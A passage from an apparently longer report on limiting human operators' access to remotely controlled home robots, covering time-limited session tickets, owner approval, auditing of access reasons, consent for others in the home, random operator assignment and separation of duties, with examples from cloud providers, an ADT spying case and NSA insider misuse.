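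### Renewal, revocation and lost connections

A shorter limit leaves less time for misuse but interrupts more jobs. The example fleet's calls last six minutes on average. If their lengths follow an exponential distribution, a simple model often used for telephone calls, about 19 percent will run past ten minutes, so operators will need at least one renewal on about 190 of the day's 1,000 calls. They would need to renew on about 435 calls with a five-minute limit and about 82 with a fifteen-minute limit. Ten minutes is a reasonable starting point, which the company could adjust for each type of chore.

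A renewal should be a new credential under the same ticket, with the same scope or a narrower one. The operator can request it, but the robot should confirm that the dishes are still in the machine. After two renewals, the system could prompt the owner to decide whether to continue. Work in another room is a new task and requires a new ticket. Otherwise, a session approved for the dishes could extend to the study without anyone approving the change.

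Revocation ends a session before its expiry. A resident should be able to do this by pressing a button on the robot or telling it to stop, and the robot should end the session without waiting for the server. The company also needs to revoke access when a supervisor sees something wrong or an operator's account appears to be stolen. Its revocation message may not reach the robot, especially if an intruder is blocking it, but the ten-minute expiry still applies. To cut off access sooner, the robot could require confirmation from the server every few seconds, but a brief server fault would then interrupt every session in the fleet.

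If the connection drops, the robot comes to a safe stop and the clock keeps running. The same operator at the same workstation may reconnect until 14:12. After that, the robot has to call again if it still needs help. The clock should not restart at each reconnection, because an operator could then keep access to the home all afternoon by disconnecting every nine minutes.

### How much access this removes

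With standing access, each of the example fleet's 40 operators could enter any of the 1,000 homes at any hour. If an operator-home-hour is one hour in which one operator could enter one home, this gives 40 × 1,000 × 24, or 960,000 operator-home-hours a day. Ticketed sessions reduce the daily total to 1,000 calls × 0.1 hour, or 100 operator-home-hours, which is a reduction by a factor of 9,600.

A much simpler rule would achieve part of that reduction. If only the 14 operators on duty could connect, and only during the ten hours when the service runs, the total would fall to 140,000. Tickets reduce it by a further factor of 1,400, to 100, assuming that access ends as soon as the work does. If every credential ran for its full ten minutes, the total would be 167. With hour-long sessions like Tau's, it would be 1,000.

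These figures measure operators' access to homes rather than their actual viewing. If each operator can watch only one home at a time, 40 operators working 24 hours a day could watch for at most 960 hours. Just-in-time access therefore cuts the maximum viewing time by a factor of about ten, not 9,600. The larger factor is the reduction in available combinations of operator, home and hour, which matters when an operator has a particular target. Standing access would let a man who wants to watch his former partner look into her home on any evening she is there.

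The Ring employee who watched thousands of recordings had no support request for them. A rule requiring a ticket to view stored video would have blocked him or forced him to invent thousands of reasons. Requiring tickets also makes a stolen password less useful, because an impostor who logs in when no robot is requesting help has nothing to connect to.

But just-in-time access does not prevent misuse during a legitimate session. In the 100 hours that remain, an operator has live video and control of the robot's arms. An operator who photographs a resident while putting away the plates has a valid ticket, the right scope and six minutes of access. Tickets do not reduce the example fleet's estimated three or four cases of misuse a year, because that estimate counts only misuse during calls.

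### Customer Lockbox and Access Approval

Cloud companies face a similar problem when their engineers need to open a customer's files to repair a fault. Microsoft states that none of its staff have ongoing permission to view customer content in Microsoft 365, its package of email and office software. An engineer who needs access must request it through an internal system called Lockbox, and a second person must approve the request. With Customer Lockbox, Microsoft added the customer to this existing approval process.

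A Customer Lockbox request begins with a support case that a Microsoft engineer cannot solve with ordinary diagnostic tools. The engineer enters the customer's name, the case number, the service concerned, a start time and an estimated duration. A manager approves the request before the customer sees it. If the customer refuses, or doesn't answer within 12 hours, the engineer gets no access. If the customer agrees, the engineer can use only a set of pre-approved commands, for four hours at most, and the system revokes the access automatically.

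Microsoft logs the engineer's actions, and the customer can search the log. The entries show "Microsoft Operator" instead of the engineer's name. A robot company could do the same, since an owner needs to know what happened and the operator may not want a customer to look them up. The company would still have to record which operator it was.

The version for Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service, lets the approver open the original support ticket and read the history of the problem before deciding. But Microsoft does not ask for the customer's approval in certain emergencies, when an engineer comes across customer data by accident during other work, or when a government legally demands the data. The exception for accidents would be a gap for households in particular, because a robot's operator could come across something private by accident in almost every session.

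Google offers a similar service. According to Google Cloud's *Overview of Access Approval*, the service signs each request cryptographically, and customers can revoke an active approval at any time. They can also supply their own signing key. The equivalent for a home robot would be a key on the owner's phone, and the robot would not connect anyone without a signature from that key. The company then could not approve a session on the owner's behalf, but an owner who lost the phone would need a safe way to replace the key.

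The sample in Google Cloud's *Anatomy of an Access Approval request* closely resembles the robot credential described above. It contains the customer's project, a support case number, an expiry time, and the country where the employee has a desk and must be physically present. However, the sample request expires after five days, and approving access to a folder also opens everything inside it, which for a home robot would be like approving access to a kitchen and opening every drawer.

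Google ties access to the support case more closely than Microsoft's documents describe. According to Google Cloud's *Approving Access Approval requests*, access ends when the approved time runs out or the reason for it is no longer valid, for example because the case has closed. But the approval covers any Google employee who meets its conditions, such as the stated reason and location, which is convenient when one shift hands a case to the next. For a home robot, a separate credential for each operator would be safer, because the owner's approval for one call would otherwise cover every operator who meets its conditions.

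These precedents show that large companies can run support without standing access. The documents contain no figures on misuse before or after approvals were introduced, so we can't tell from them how much misuse the approvals prevented. The customers are also organizations, which can appoint several administrators to watch for requests, whereas a robot's owner may be asleep or in a meeting. Microsoft warns customers of Power Platform, its set of tools for building business software, that waiting for their approval can delay support or prolong an outage.

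### 1X's rule that the owner lets the operator in

SMARTmania reports that 1X needs the owner's agreement once to schedule a session and again to admit the Expert. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* adds that operators control NEO only on request and that owners can end a scheduled task at any time. The Jerusalem Post reports that operators need the homeowner's approval to take control. 1X's launch announcement, by Jang and colleagues, mentions the scheduling but not the admission, so the evidence for the second step comes from press reports.

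| | Customer Lockbox for Microsoft 365 | Google Access Approval | 1X's NEO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts the request | Microsoft engineer working on a support case | Google employee with a stated reason | Owner |
| Who agrees | Microsoft manager, then the customer | Customer | Owner, by voice or phone |
| If the customer does not answer | Request lapses after 12 hours | Request lapses after 14 days or at its own expiry | No session |
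| Longest access | Four hours | Until the time the customer picks | Not published |
| Ends with the task | Not stated | Yes, when the support case closes | Not published |

1X's rule is stronger than the cloud services' rules in who makes the request. It comes from the person whose home it is, so operators don't fill in a form where they could invent a reason. The owner also decides at the moment of entry and can see whether a child is in the bath, which nobody could know when approving a Thursday afternoon session on Monday.

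The published accounts don't specify a maximum session length, whether the operator loses access as soon as the chore is finished, or what happens after a lost connection. They also don't specify whether the robot itself blocks an operator whom nobody has admitted or relies on 1X's servers to do so. Because operators are admitted by voice, a visitor or a young child might be able to let one in. If NEO does not recognize who is speaking, a confirmation on the owner's phone would be safer.

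Owners also need to know what they are agreeing to. BGR reports that the operator both sees and hears through the robot. If that is right, an owner who thinks only about what is visible in the kitchen may let the operator overhear a private phone call.

### Invented tickets and tickets left open

Only the robot or its owner should be able to open a ticket. An operator who could open one would effectively have standing access, because a made-up reason such as "check robot" would work for any home. Each ticket should give a reason from a fixed list of faults and chores, with the robot's own measurements attached.

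Some legitimate requests will still start with the company. Azure's Customer Lockbox also covers problems that Microsoft identifies itself, and a robot maker may notice a failing motor before the owner does. These requests deserve more suspicion than the others because the people who want access also supply the reason for it. The company could show them to the owner and wait for an answer, except in an emergency.

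A patient operator could also engineer a genuine call, for example by ending a session with the robot wedged beside an open bedroom door, so that it soon calls for help. If the system assigned that call to somebody else, the first operator would gain nothing without that person's help. The company could also look for operators whose sessions lead unusually often to another call within the hour.

Leaving a ticket open takes less effort, and a careless operator may do it by accident. Google's rule that access ends when the case closes does not help while the case stays open, so the time limit matters too. Suppose one call in twenty on the example fleet stayed open for an hour because someone forgot to close it. Those 50 calls would account for 50 operator-home-hours and the other 950 for 95, raising the day's total from 100 to 145. A ten-minute expiry that operators cannot renew unless the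 robot accepts the request would prevent most of that increase. The robot could also end a session after a minute without a command.

### Checking the reason against other records

A company can check the reason given in a ticket by looking for independent evidence of it. *Explanation-Based Auditing* (Fabbri and LeFevre, 2011) tested this idea on one week of the access log at the University of Michigan Health System, which covered about 4.5 million accesses by 12,000 staff to the records of 124,000 patients. The study measured how many of these accesses other data the hospital already held could explain.

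In their method, an explanation is a chain of links in the database from the patient to the employee who opened the record. If Alice had an appointment with Dr. Dave, the appointment explains why Dr. Dave looked at her file. If a nurse looked too, the chain needs another link, such as evidence that the nurse works with Dr. Dave. The hospital's database did not record who worked with whom, so the researchers grouped employees who tended to open the same patients' records. They built the groups from the first six days of the log and tested them on the seventh.

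With these groups, they could explain over 94 percent of all accesses. *Adoption and Effectiveness of AI-Based Anomaly Detection* (2026), a paper on health data exchange, repeats that figure in its summary of the study. The figure can mislead because most of the accesses were repeats, and the method treated an earlier look by the same employee as an explanation for the next one. Under that rule, all of a snooper's repeat accesses would count as explained. For first accesses, simple links to an appointment, a visit or a document explained only about 11 percent. Adding orders for medicines, laboratory tests and scans, along with the inferred work groups, raised this to 73 percent.

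The looser rules also matched accesses that had never happened. To test for this, the researchers mixed the real log with an equal number of fake accesses that paired employees and patients at random. With one version of the work groups, about 93 percent of the explained accesses were real, a measure called precision. When the researchers added the medical orders, precision fell to 66 percent, so about a third of the explained accesses were fake. Real snooping would probably be harder to catch than random pairings, since people tend to look up colleagues, neighbours and relatives.

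The study is good evidence that reasons for access can be checked on a large scale. It is weaker evidence that these checks catch misuse, because the researchers had no list of known snoopers to test against. Many unexplained accesses were probably innocent. Accesses by nurses who helped other departments with intravenous lines were among the hardest to explain, because the data did not record why they had treated each patient.

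A robot company has several advantages over the hospital that Fabbri and LeFevre studied. They reconstructed reasons for access after the fact, medical students there could change departments every week, and an overly strict rule might have harmed a patient. A robot operator's work comes as separate calls, so the company can demand a reason before each session and compare the ticket with the robot's own data. That data should show several failed grips in the kitchen before a call about a wet glass, and a fall or a stalled motor before a rescue. A previous session in the same home should never count as a reason for another.

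If 94 percent of the example fleet's calls matched such evidence, 60 a day would not. A reviewer who spent two minutes on each could check them all in two hours. Most would be due to faulty sensors or badly worded requests, but the reviewer would be much more likely to find an invented call this way than by picking sessions at random.

Denmark checks whether doctors had a reason to open a patient's national health record. According to *Nationwide citizen access to their health data*, the system looks for a hospital admission, a payment to a general practitioner or a referral to a specialist, and the patient receives a letter if it finds none. Auditors also check a random sample of the logs. They find a small number of abuses each year, a few of them serious enough to lead to a criminal sentence. A robot company could similarly notify owners of any session without a matching fault or booking.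 This has an advantage over asking owners to approve every session, because it contacts them only when there is something unusual to review.

### Owners who approve without reading

An owner's approval protects the home only if the owner pays attention to the request. Experience with phones is discouraging. In *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt, Ha and colleagues studied the screens that Android then showed users before they installed an app, which listed what the app could access. They surveyed 308 users online and watched 25 others choose and install apps in person.

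Only 17.5 percent of the survey's respondents said they had looked at the permissions the last time they installed an app. Even among the 42 people whose answers placed them in the group most concerned about privacy, only 40.5 percent said they had looked. The observations gave a similar result. Of the 24 participants the researchers could classify, four looked at the permissions, ten knew about them but did not look, and ten did not know they were there.

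People who looked at permissions did not necessarily understand them. Each survey respondent received three questions about what particular permissions allowed, and only 8 of the 302 who answered all three got them all right. Headings may have misled some respondents. The permission to make telephone calls appeared under "Services that cost you money", and almost as many people thought it let an app charge their credit card as correctly answered that it allowed calls.

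Owners may stop reading access requests when they see them often. Each robot in the example fleet calls for help once a day, so an owner who approves every call will see 365 requests a year. Three participants in the study by Felt and colleagues volunteered that they used to look at software permissions but had stopped. A request to let a stranger operate the robot in the kitchen is easier to understand than a list of software permissions, and it probably gets more attention the first time. But after approving 200 requests for help with wet glasses without a problem, an owner may well approve the next one without noticing that it is for the bedroom.

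Better wording would help a little. "An operator wants to see the kitchen for ten minutes because the robot dropped a glass" gives the owner more to judge than "Allow assistance?" Asking less often would probably help more. The owner could agree in advance to kitchen calls on weekday afternoons, and the company would then ask only about other rooms and times. Google's system has a similar category for requests that a customer's own policy approves. Owners may make the policy too broad, so it should expire after a few months and never cover bedrooms or bathrooms.

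Another approach, which Felt and colleagues attribute to other researchers, is to build permission into something the user already does. 1X's scheduling works roughly like this. An owner who books help with the laundry has chosen the chore and the time, and can reasonably expect somebody to see the laundry room. Booking is more deliberate than tapping "yes" on a message that interrupts dinner. But booking doesn't cover a robot that gets stuck unexpectedly, which is when the owner is most likely to be busy or away.

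### Consent for other people in the home

An owner's consent to being seen by operators doesn't necessarily cover everyone else in the home. An adult housemate has as much interest in not being watched at breakfast as the owner does, even if the owner paid for the robot. A parent has to decide for a small child, but a fifteen-year-old should have a say in who sees her bedroom. A guest may not know that the robot has an operator.

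Cameras and speakers already cause this problem. For *These cameras are just like the Eye of Sauron*, He, Lei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 domestic workers in the United Kingdom about smart devices in their employers' homes and their own. Their review of earlier research found that the person who installs a device generally sets the terms of its use, and that owners are less willing to tell domestic workers about devices than to tell family or friends. They also found from the interviews that vague agency contracts and limited training make it harder for workers to object. Neither the review nor the interviews covered robots with remote operators, but a cleaner who can't ask an employer to turn off a fixed camera is unlikely to find it easier to ask about a camera on a robot.

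A cleaner's agreement therefore means little if she could lose her job for refusing, and a clause in an agency contract would do more to protect the company from complaints than to keep her from being watched. It would be better not to depend on her agreement. The owner could schedule sessions outside her working hours, and if a call came while she was there, the robot could show her to the operator only as an outline.

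For everyone else, a sensible rule is that only the owner can admit an operator but anyone present can send the operator away. The robot would announce the session aloud and wait a few seconds before turning on the video, so that a guest could object or leave the room. Any resident or visitor could then end the session by voice or with the button. Children would sometimes end a session for fun and delay the task, but that is a minor drawback of giving a veto to people who never signed the contract. The veto would still do little to protect someone who is asleep, very young or afraid of the owner.

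The owner can also be a threat to others in the home. He et al. cite research on how smart home devices make it harder for victims of domestic violence to detect and escape abuse. Since NEO's owner can also act as its operator, a violent partner who owns one could use it to watch the victim at home. Requiring the owner's approval would not protect the victim, because the owner would be approving their own session. The announcement, the coloured lights and the stop button should therefore work in the owner's sessions too, and the owner should not be able to turn them off.

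## Blind assignment: preventing operators from choosing homes

A ticket shows that a robot has asked for help, but an operator who can browse open tickets can still wait for one from a particular address. Under blind assignment, a system chooses which home each operator serves and hides the home's identity from the operator as far as possible.

Several kinds of misuse depend on choosing the home. An operator who is stalking someone, seeking revenge, or curious about a neighbour or a famous footballer needs access to a particular home. A burglar may not care which home it is, but has to know where it is. Blind assignment does little to stop misuse that can happen in any home, such as photographing people who are undressed.

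### The ADT technician who let himself back in

Telesforo Aviles serviced home security systems around Dallas for ADT, an American alarm company whose customers can watch their cameras through an online account. According to *ADT Technician Pleads Guilty to Hacking Home Security Footage* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of Texas, 2021), he routinely added his personal email address to customers' accounts, which gave him live video from their homes. He told some customers that he had to add himself temporarily to "test" the system, and added himself to other customers' accounts without telling them.

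Aviles noted which homes had attractive women and logged in to those accounts repeatedly. He watched women undressed and couples having sex. He admitted opening about 200 accounts more than 9,600 times over four and a half years. He pleaded guilty to computer fraud in January 2021, and that June a judge sentenced him to 52 months in prison. One victim told the court that what he did was arguably worse for her than a burglary in a house with no alarm, according to prosecutors in *ADT Technician Sentenced for Hacking Home Security Footage* (2021).

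The spying ended because a customer noticed an unfamiliar email address on their account and called the company, according to SDM's *ADT Facing Lawsuits After Employee Caught Spying on Customers for 7 Years*. ADT then found that Aviles had done the same to other customers, 220 accounts in all. It dismissed him and reported him to law enforcement in April 2020. None of these sources credits ADT's own monitoring with the discovery. The seven years in SDM's headline come from lawsuits against ADT, while Aviles admitted to four and a half.

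ADT said he had abused a "service mode" in its software during appointments, and promised to remove the function in the next update. A law journal article, *ADT Security Company Fails to Secure Homes from its own Employees*, claims that company policy let technicians add their addresses for installation work. ADT and the prosecutors both say he broke company policy, but the software allowed what he did in either case.

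Aviles met customers through service appointments and chose his victims from among them afterwards. A robot operator could do the same after seeing a resident in a randomly assigned session. Blind assignment therefore has to prevent operators from choosing to return to a home, as well as from choosing it initially.

### Employees who looked up their partners

Other insiders look up someone they already know. The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications for the US government. Its Office of the Inspector General (2013) described 12 substantiated cases since January 2003 in which people had intentionally misused the agency's interception systems. In at least seven of them, the target was a current or former spouse or partner.

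One woman found a foreign number in her husband's phone, suspected an affair and put the number under surveillance, which captured her husband's voice. A man monitored his girlfriend's telephone for about a month to find out whether she was involved with local officials who might get him into trouble. On his first day with access, a member of the military searched for six email addresses belonging to a former girlfriend, and he later testified that he had wanted to practise.

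In one case, an employee searched for his home phone number and his girlfriend's number. The system automatically blocked the first search because the number belonged to an American, but the block did not cover his girlfriend's number, and he looked at the records of her calls.

Reviews of search logs uncovered at least four of the cases, including the one involving the former girlfriend, which was found within four days. Several others emerged only because employees confessed, some of them around the time of a polygraph test. One confession came seven years after the search. Another employee listened to women's calls for about five years before a woman he was sleeping with grew suspicious and told a colleague.

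The letter can't show how common such searches were, because it covers only misuse that somebody discovered and an investigation confirmed. It is better evidence of motive, since it shows that people used a powerful search tool on those closest to them. They usually began with a telephone number or an email address, so removing the search field would have blocked most of these cases, though not that of Aviles, who was already in the customer's home.

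### How a call reaches an operator

When robot 614 requests help with a wet glass, the server lists the operators who are on duty, free and qualified for the task. It removes anyone with a known link to the household, picks one of the others at random and connects that person. The operator sees the task, the room and a label that the system generated for this session. The session credential contains the robot's number, but the workstation can pass the credential on without displaying the number. If operators could see the number, they would recognize the home the next time.

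- The operator's software has no search by name, address or robot number, and no list of open tickets. Staff who arrange deliveries use a separate system.
- The draw is random. Giving the next call to whoever has waited longest is fair but predictable, and an operator who knows when a former partner's robot does the laundry could time a break to be next in line. With a random draw among four free operators, the chance is one in four.
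- For a session booked in advance, the system draws the operator when the session begins. Nobody can then swap shifts to get it.
- The software hides indirect clues to the location, such as the name of the home's wireless network, the local weather and any name the owner has given the robot.
- Operators cannot trade calls, and the company limits how often they may refuse one.

To avoid assigning operators to the homes of people they know, the company can ask operators to list their acquaintances, but a man who wants to watch his former wife will leave her out. The system therefore also needs information he doesn't control, such as his past addresses and emergency contacts. Owners should be able to block a person by name without giving a reason. The system should accept every name without revealing whether it matches anyone. Otherwise, an operator could list his former wife to find out whether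 she has a robot.

Sending calls to a distant city reduces the chance that the operator and the resident know each other. Tau instead serves its San Francisco customers with operators who work at its facility in the same city. KTVU reports that one of Tau's robots makes weekly visits in two neighbourhoods, the Mission and Noe Valley, so an operator who drives it knows roughly where the home is. Operators are easier to supervise when they work on site, and a company with supervised sites in two cities could keep that advantage while having each site serve the other city's homes. The published accounts of Tau and NEO do not explain how operators are assigned to homes.

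### The chance of reaching one particular home

In the example fleet, each home calls once a day and, averaged over all shifts, each of the 40 operators is equally likely to get the call. The chance that a given operator doesn't get a particular home's call is 39/40 on any one day and (39/40)^30, or about 47 percent, on all of 30 days. The operator therefore has about a 53 percent chance of getting at least one call from that home within 30 days. With 400 operators, the chance is about 7 percent.

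| Operators in the pool | One operator reaches a given home within 30 days | Within a year | Different operators who enter that home in 30 days, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 4 |
| 40 | 53% | Over 99.9% | 21 |
| 400 | 7% | 60% | 29 |
| 4,000 | 0.7% | 9% | 30 |

At a small company, blind assignment does not keep a stalker out of a home. An operator in the example fleet who wants to see a particular home will more likely than not be connected to it within a month, and almost certainly within a year. But the operator can't choose the place or time. Over 30 days, the operator will average three-quarters of a call to that home, or four and a half minutes, and calls come when the robot needs help, such as after dropping something in the kitchen, rather than when the operator would most like to look. Only a pool of several hundred operators makes any contact unlikely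 for months.

In the ADT case, Aviles opened each account 48 times on average. In four and a half years, an operator in the example fleet would enter each of the 1,000 homes about 41 times by chance. But Aviles picked those homes for the women who lived there, and he could log in at any time and watch for as long as he liked.

Tau's pool of operators will probably stay small for some time. The company plans to reach 1,000 cleanings a week in San Francisco by 2027, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *How Much Does Tau Robotics' Home Cleaning Robot Cost?*, which relays a CBS News report. If each cleaning uses two robots for an hour, and an operator spends 25 hours a week in sessions, Tau will need about 80 operators. With random assignment, each operator would have a 73 percent chance of entering a given weekly customer's home within a year, for an hour at a time.

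### Refused calls

These figures assume that operators take the calls they get. Refusing calls gives back some of the choice that random assignment removed.

Suppose an operator sees the robot's picture before accepting a call, and turns down every home except the one he is looking for. He is on shift for 35 percent of the fleet's hours. Because he takes no other calls, he is always free when that home's call comes during his shift, and competes for it with about three other free operators. His chance of getting the call rises from 2.5 percent to almost 9 percent on an average day, and from 53 to about 94 percent over 30 days.

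Operators should have to accept or refuse a call before they see anything of the home. They still need to be able to leave afterwards, for example if a resident abuses them or they recognize a friend. An operator who reports knowing the household should lose that call and all later calls from the same home. This does no harm to an honest operator and gives a dishonest one no advantage. Other refused calls go back into the draw without the person who refused, and repeated refusals go to a supervisor. The system should count a dropped connection as a refusal if the operator doesn't return, so that operators can't avoid a recorded refusal by unplugging a network cable.

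Random routing also has to apply to supervisors and engineers. Anyone who can override it can choose a home for themselves or for a friend, which is a reason to split control over the routing rules among more than one person.

### What the operator recognizes once inside

Blind assignment hides the address from the operator, and it works best before a session begins. During the session, the operator may identify the home from an addressed envelope, family photographs, a school timetable or the view from a window. Privacy then depends on limits on what the camera shows and what the robot may pick up.

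Blind assignment protects less against burglary than against stalking. Even an operator who recognizes a home can't arrange to return to it through the company's system. But a bribed operator doesn't need to return if one session shows an address, an expensive watch and a calendar with the family's holiday dates.

Operators can also learn to recognize a home by its furniture, even if the session label changes every time. If 400 operators served the same homes instead of 40, each would see a given kitchen about once a year instead of nine times, and so would have much less to remember.

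### Language and skill

A matching rule can shrink the pool of operators who serve a given resident. If a resident speaks only Spanish and four of the 40 operators speak it, those four share all her calls. At one call a day, each enters her home about 91 times a year. Splitting the pool this way also makes callers wait longer.

Skill matching can even let operators deliberately choose homes again. An operator who knows that a former partner's robot usually calls for help with laundry could claim to be good at laundry. Scientific conferences have the same problem, because their software assigns papers partly by the expertise and interests that reviewers report. *A One-Size-Fits-All Approach to Improving Randomness in Paper Assignment* (2023) explains that dishonest reviewers can misstate both to look like an excellent match to the software for a paper they are targeting.

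*Mitigating Manipulation in Peer Review via Randomized Reviewer Assignments* (Jecmen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) describes a way to limit this manipulation while keeping the matching. The organizers cap the probability that each reviewer receives each paper, and they can lower the cap for a reviewer who has worked with the author. The algorithm then finds the random assignment with the best expected match between reviewers and papers within those caps. On data reconstructed from a 2018 machine-learning conference, a cap of 50 percent for every pair kept 90.8 percent of the best possible match quality.

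*Counterfactual Evaluation of Peer-Review Assignment Policies* (2023) reports that OpenReview, a platform for managing reviews, has included the method since 2021, and that the AAAI artificial intelligence conference used it in 2022 and 2023. Jecmen and colleagues tested it on past data and a simulated malicious reviewer, so they could measure the small loss in match quality but not how much real misconduct the method prevents.

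A robot company would need a much lower cap than 50 percent because operators are assigned every day, while reviewers are assigned once per conference. An operator with a 50 percent chance of being assigned to a particular home each day would have a 99 percent chance of being assigned there at least once in a week. But if only four Spanish-speaking operators handle all of a resident's calls, the cap can't be lower than 25 percent.

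It helps to match operators by language only when the task needs it. A robot that can't grip a glass seldom needs an operator who speaks the owner's language. If one call in ten requires Spanish and the other nine go to the whole pool, each Spanish speaker's chance of reaching the home within 30 days falls from over 99.9 percent to 77 percent. That chance is still high, and a company that serves many languages would need more speakers of each. The company should also test its operators' skills itself rather than rely on what they claim.

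### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Evidence that random assignment changes behaviour comes mainly from research on corruption. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reported a two-year field experiment with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. Industrial plants there had to submit yearly pollution audits, but each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants in the control group, which kept this system, reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, less than a proper audit usually cost, and some auditors apparently didn't take all the measurements.

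The researchers randomly divided 473 plants into a treatment group of 233 and a control group of 240. They made four changes for the treatment plants.

- They assigned auditors at random.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
- Independent engineering colleges rechecked a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, without warning the plants.
- In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the rechecks.

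In the control group, auditors falsely reported 29 percent of readings as within the legal limit. They reported 7 percent of readings for dust from boiler chimneys as above the limit, while rechecks found 59 percent above it. Auditors at plants in the treatment group were 80 percent less likely to file a false report of compliance. Those plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, presumably because they expected the regulator to find out about their emissions.

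Some audit firms worked for both groups at once and reported more honestly at plants in the treatment group, which suggests that the new rules changed their behaviour, rather than that better auditors had joined the scheme. But Duflo and colleagues introduced all four changes together, so they could not measure the effect of random assignment alone. They argued that random assignment would not have been enough without a fee that covered the work, and that without random assignment, auditors would still have profited from a reputation for leniency. For a robot company, the lesson is to combine random routing with checks on what operators do in their sessions.

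### Bribery between strangers

A laboratory experiment isolates the effect of changing partners more cleanly. When the German government planned to rotate officials in posts at risk of corruption, Abbink tested the idea with a bribery game at the University of Bonn (*Staff Rotation*, 1999; journal version, *Staff rotation as an anti-corruption policy*, 2004).

One player acted as a firm and the other as an official, but the instructions never mentioned bribery. In each of 30 rounds, the firm could offer the official up to nine talers, the game's currency. If the official accepted, the gift tripled in value, and both players faced a 0.3 percent risk of losing all their earnings. The official then chose between two options. The harmful one earned the firm an extra 20 talers, cost the official six, and took three from each of the 16 other participants.

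Abbink randomly re-matched 54 participants after every round and compared them with 18 fixed pairs from an earlier experiment. With re-matching, the average bribe offer was 44 percent lower, at 1.65 talers instead of 2.93, and officials chose the harmful option in 14.3 percent of rounds instead of 43.3 percent. Officials also reciprocated less often when a firm did offer a bribe.

Later experiments found broadly similar results, but they differ on whose behaviour changes. In *Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle*, Fisar, Krčál and colleagues (2020) studied officials who had committed to repaying bribes. With rotation, officials accepted fewer bribes and made fewer harmful decisions, but the share of firms offering bribes did not change. In *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany*, officials in both countries repaid bribes less often when they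 were paired with strangers, and the German firms offered fewer and smaller bribes.

These results apply best to bribed operators. A burglar who wants a report on one particular house has to find an operator who can see it. With random assignment in the example fleet, the burglar would have to bribe 20 operators for an even chance of a look inside on a given day, or bribe one and wait about four weeks. The results apply much less to voyeurs, because re-matching disrupts bribery by separating two people who need to trust each other, and Aviles acted alone. The case for using blind assignment against people like him is based on how he and the NSA employees found their targets rather than on an experiment.

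### The case for a familiar operator

Blind assignment also has drawbacks for the residents it protects. In the example fleet, about 21 different operators enter a home in a month, which many residents would find worse than having the same one every day. Somebody with dementia may be frightened by a new voice from the robot each morning. A familiar operator knows where the serving bowls go and that the dog attacks the robot's feet, and may notice that a resident who is always up by nine is still in bed. Familiarity can also shorten calls, which means less time on camera.

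Random assignment also doesn't reduce the number of calls that a dishonest operator handles. It spreads them over all 1,000 homes, whereas with fixed assignments each of the 40 operators would serve the same 25 homes every day. An operator who photographs whoever is in view would therefore harm more households under random assignment.

However, bribery flourished in long relationships in Abbink's experiment. An operator who serves the same home for a long time also learns when it is empty and where the money is. The residents who gain most from a familiar operator are often the least able to notice that something is wrong or to complain about it.

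A household can have familiar operators even if operators cannot choose homes. The company could randomly assign a team of four to a frail resident, route each of her calls to one of them at random, and replace one member every few months. She or her family could dismiss anyone on the team. Because each member would enter her home about 91 times a year, the company should review more of those sessions than usual. Limiting how long operators serve a home would not be enough by itself. Gujarat already barred audit firms from serving the same plant for more than three years in a row, but false reports were still common.

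For most other households, written notes can replace part of what a familiar operator knows. A note that the bowls go to the left of the sink, or that the dog should be in another room, helps any operator without identifying anyone. Notes don't create trust, but few people need to know and trust a particular operator for chores like emptying the dishwasher.

Random routing also lets the company measure how much an operator's familiarity with a home helps. *Counterfactual Evaluation of Peer-Review Assignment Policies* uses the randomness in past assignments to estimate how well other assignment rules would have worked. A robot company could similarly compare calls randomly assigned to operators who had worked in the home many times with calls randomly assigned to newcomers. If familiar operators finish much faster or break fewer things in certain kinds of household, the company has good reason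 to give those households a fixed team. If the difference is a few seconds a call, it has little reason to give up random assignment.

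## Separation of duties: splitting control of the robot, the rules and the records

Scopes, tickets and random routing all depend on settings that someone at the company can change. An operator who can also change the routing rules can connect to the robot in a former partner's home whenever it requests help. Separation of duties splits a process so that no one person can carry out all its steps.

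David Clark and David Wilson made separation of duties central to commercial computer security in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987). In their example, a company buying goods has to order them, check the invoice against the order, confirm that the goods have arrived, and authorize the payment. An employee who could do all four could pay an invented supplier for goods that never existed. One person can still do more than one step. Li, Tripunitara and Bizri (2007), in *On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty*, suggest that whoever places the order might also record the invoice, provided that someone else authorizes the payment.

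Separation of duties is control AC-5 in the NIST catalogue. NIST asks organizations to document which duties need separating and to set access rights to match. It mostly leaves the choice of duties to them, but it specifies that staff who administer access should not also administer the audit function. It also warns that violations can span several systems. For example, someone at a robot company might be an ordinary supervisor in the system that runs the robots but have full control of the cloud storage that holds the video, and a check of either system alone would find nothing wrong.

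Two-person authorization differs from separation of duties in that two people must agree to a single step. A company separates duties when one employee writes a change to the blurring software and another installs it on the robots. Requiring two employees to confirm before anyone can delete a month of recordings is two-person authorization. The terms overlap in the literature, and Li and colleagues treat the "two-man rule" of banks and armies as another name for separation of duties.

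### Permanent and case-by-case separation

Simon and Zurko (1997), in *Separation of Duty in Role-Based Environments*, describe a static and a dynamic form of the control. Under the static form, no one may ever hold two conflicting roles. If the example fleet used it for log review, no log reviewer could work as an operator. This is easy to enforce, because the company only has to check for conflicts when it assigns a role. But Simon and Zurko consider it unrealistic, since people often have good reasons to act in both roles. A reviewer who has operated robots will understand an odd arm movement better than one who hasn't, and the company may need her to fill in when many operators are sick.

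Under the dynamic form, one person may hold both roles but can't do both steps in the same case. For example, an operator could review other people's sessions but never her own. The system has to record who did what on each ticket and check that record before each step.

A weaker dynamic rule only stops a person from using both roles at the same time. Li and colleagues point out that this does not separate duties. An operator could end a session at 14:08, log in again as a reviewer and approve that session at 14:09.

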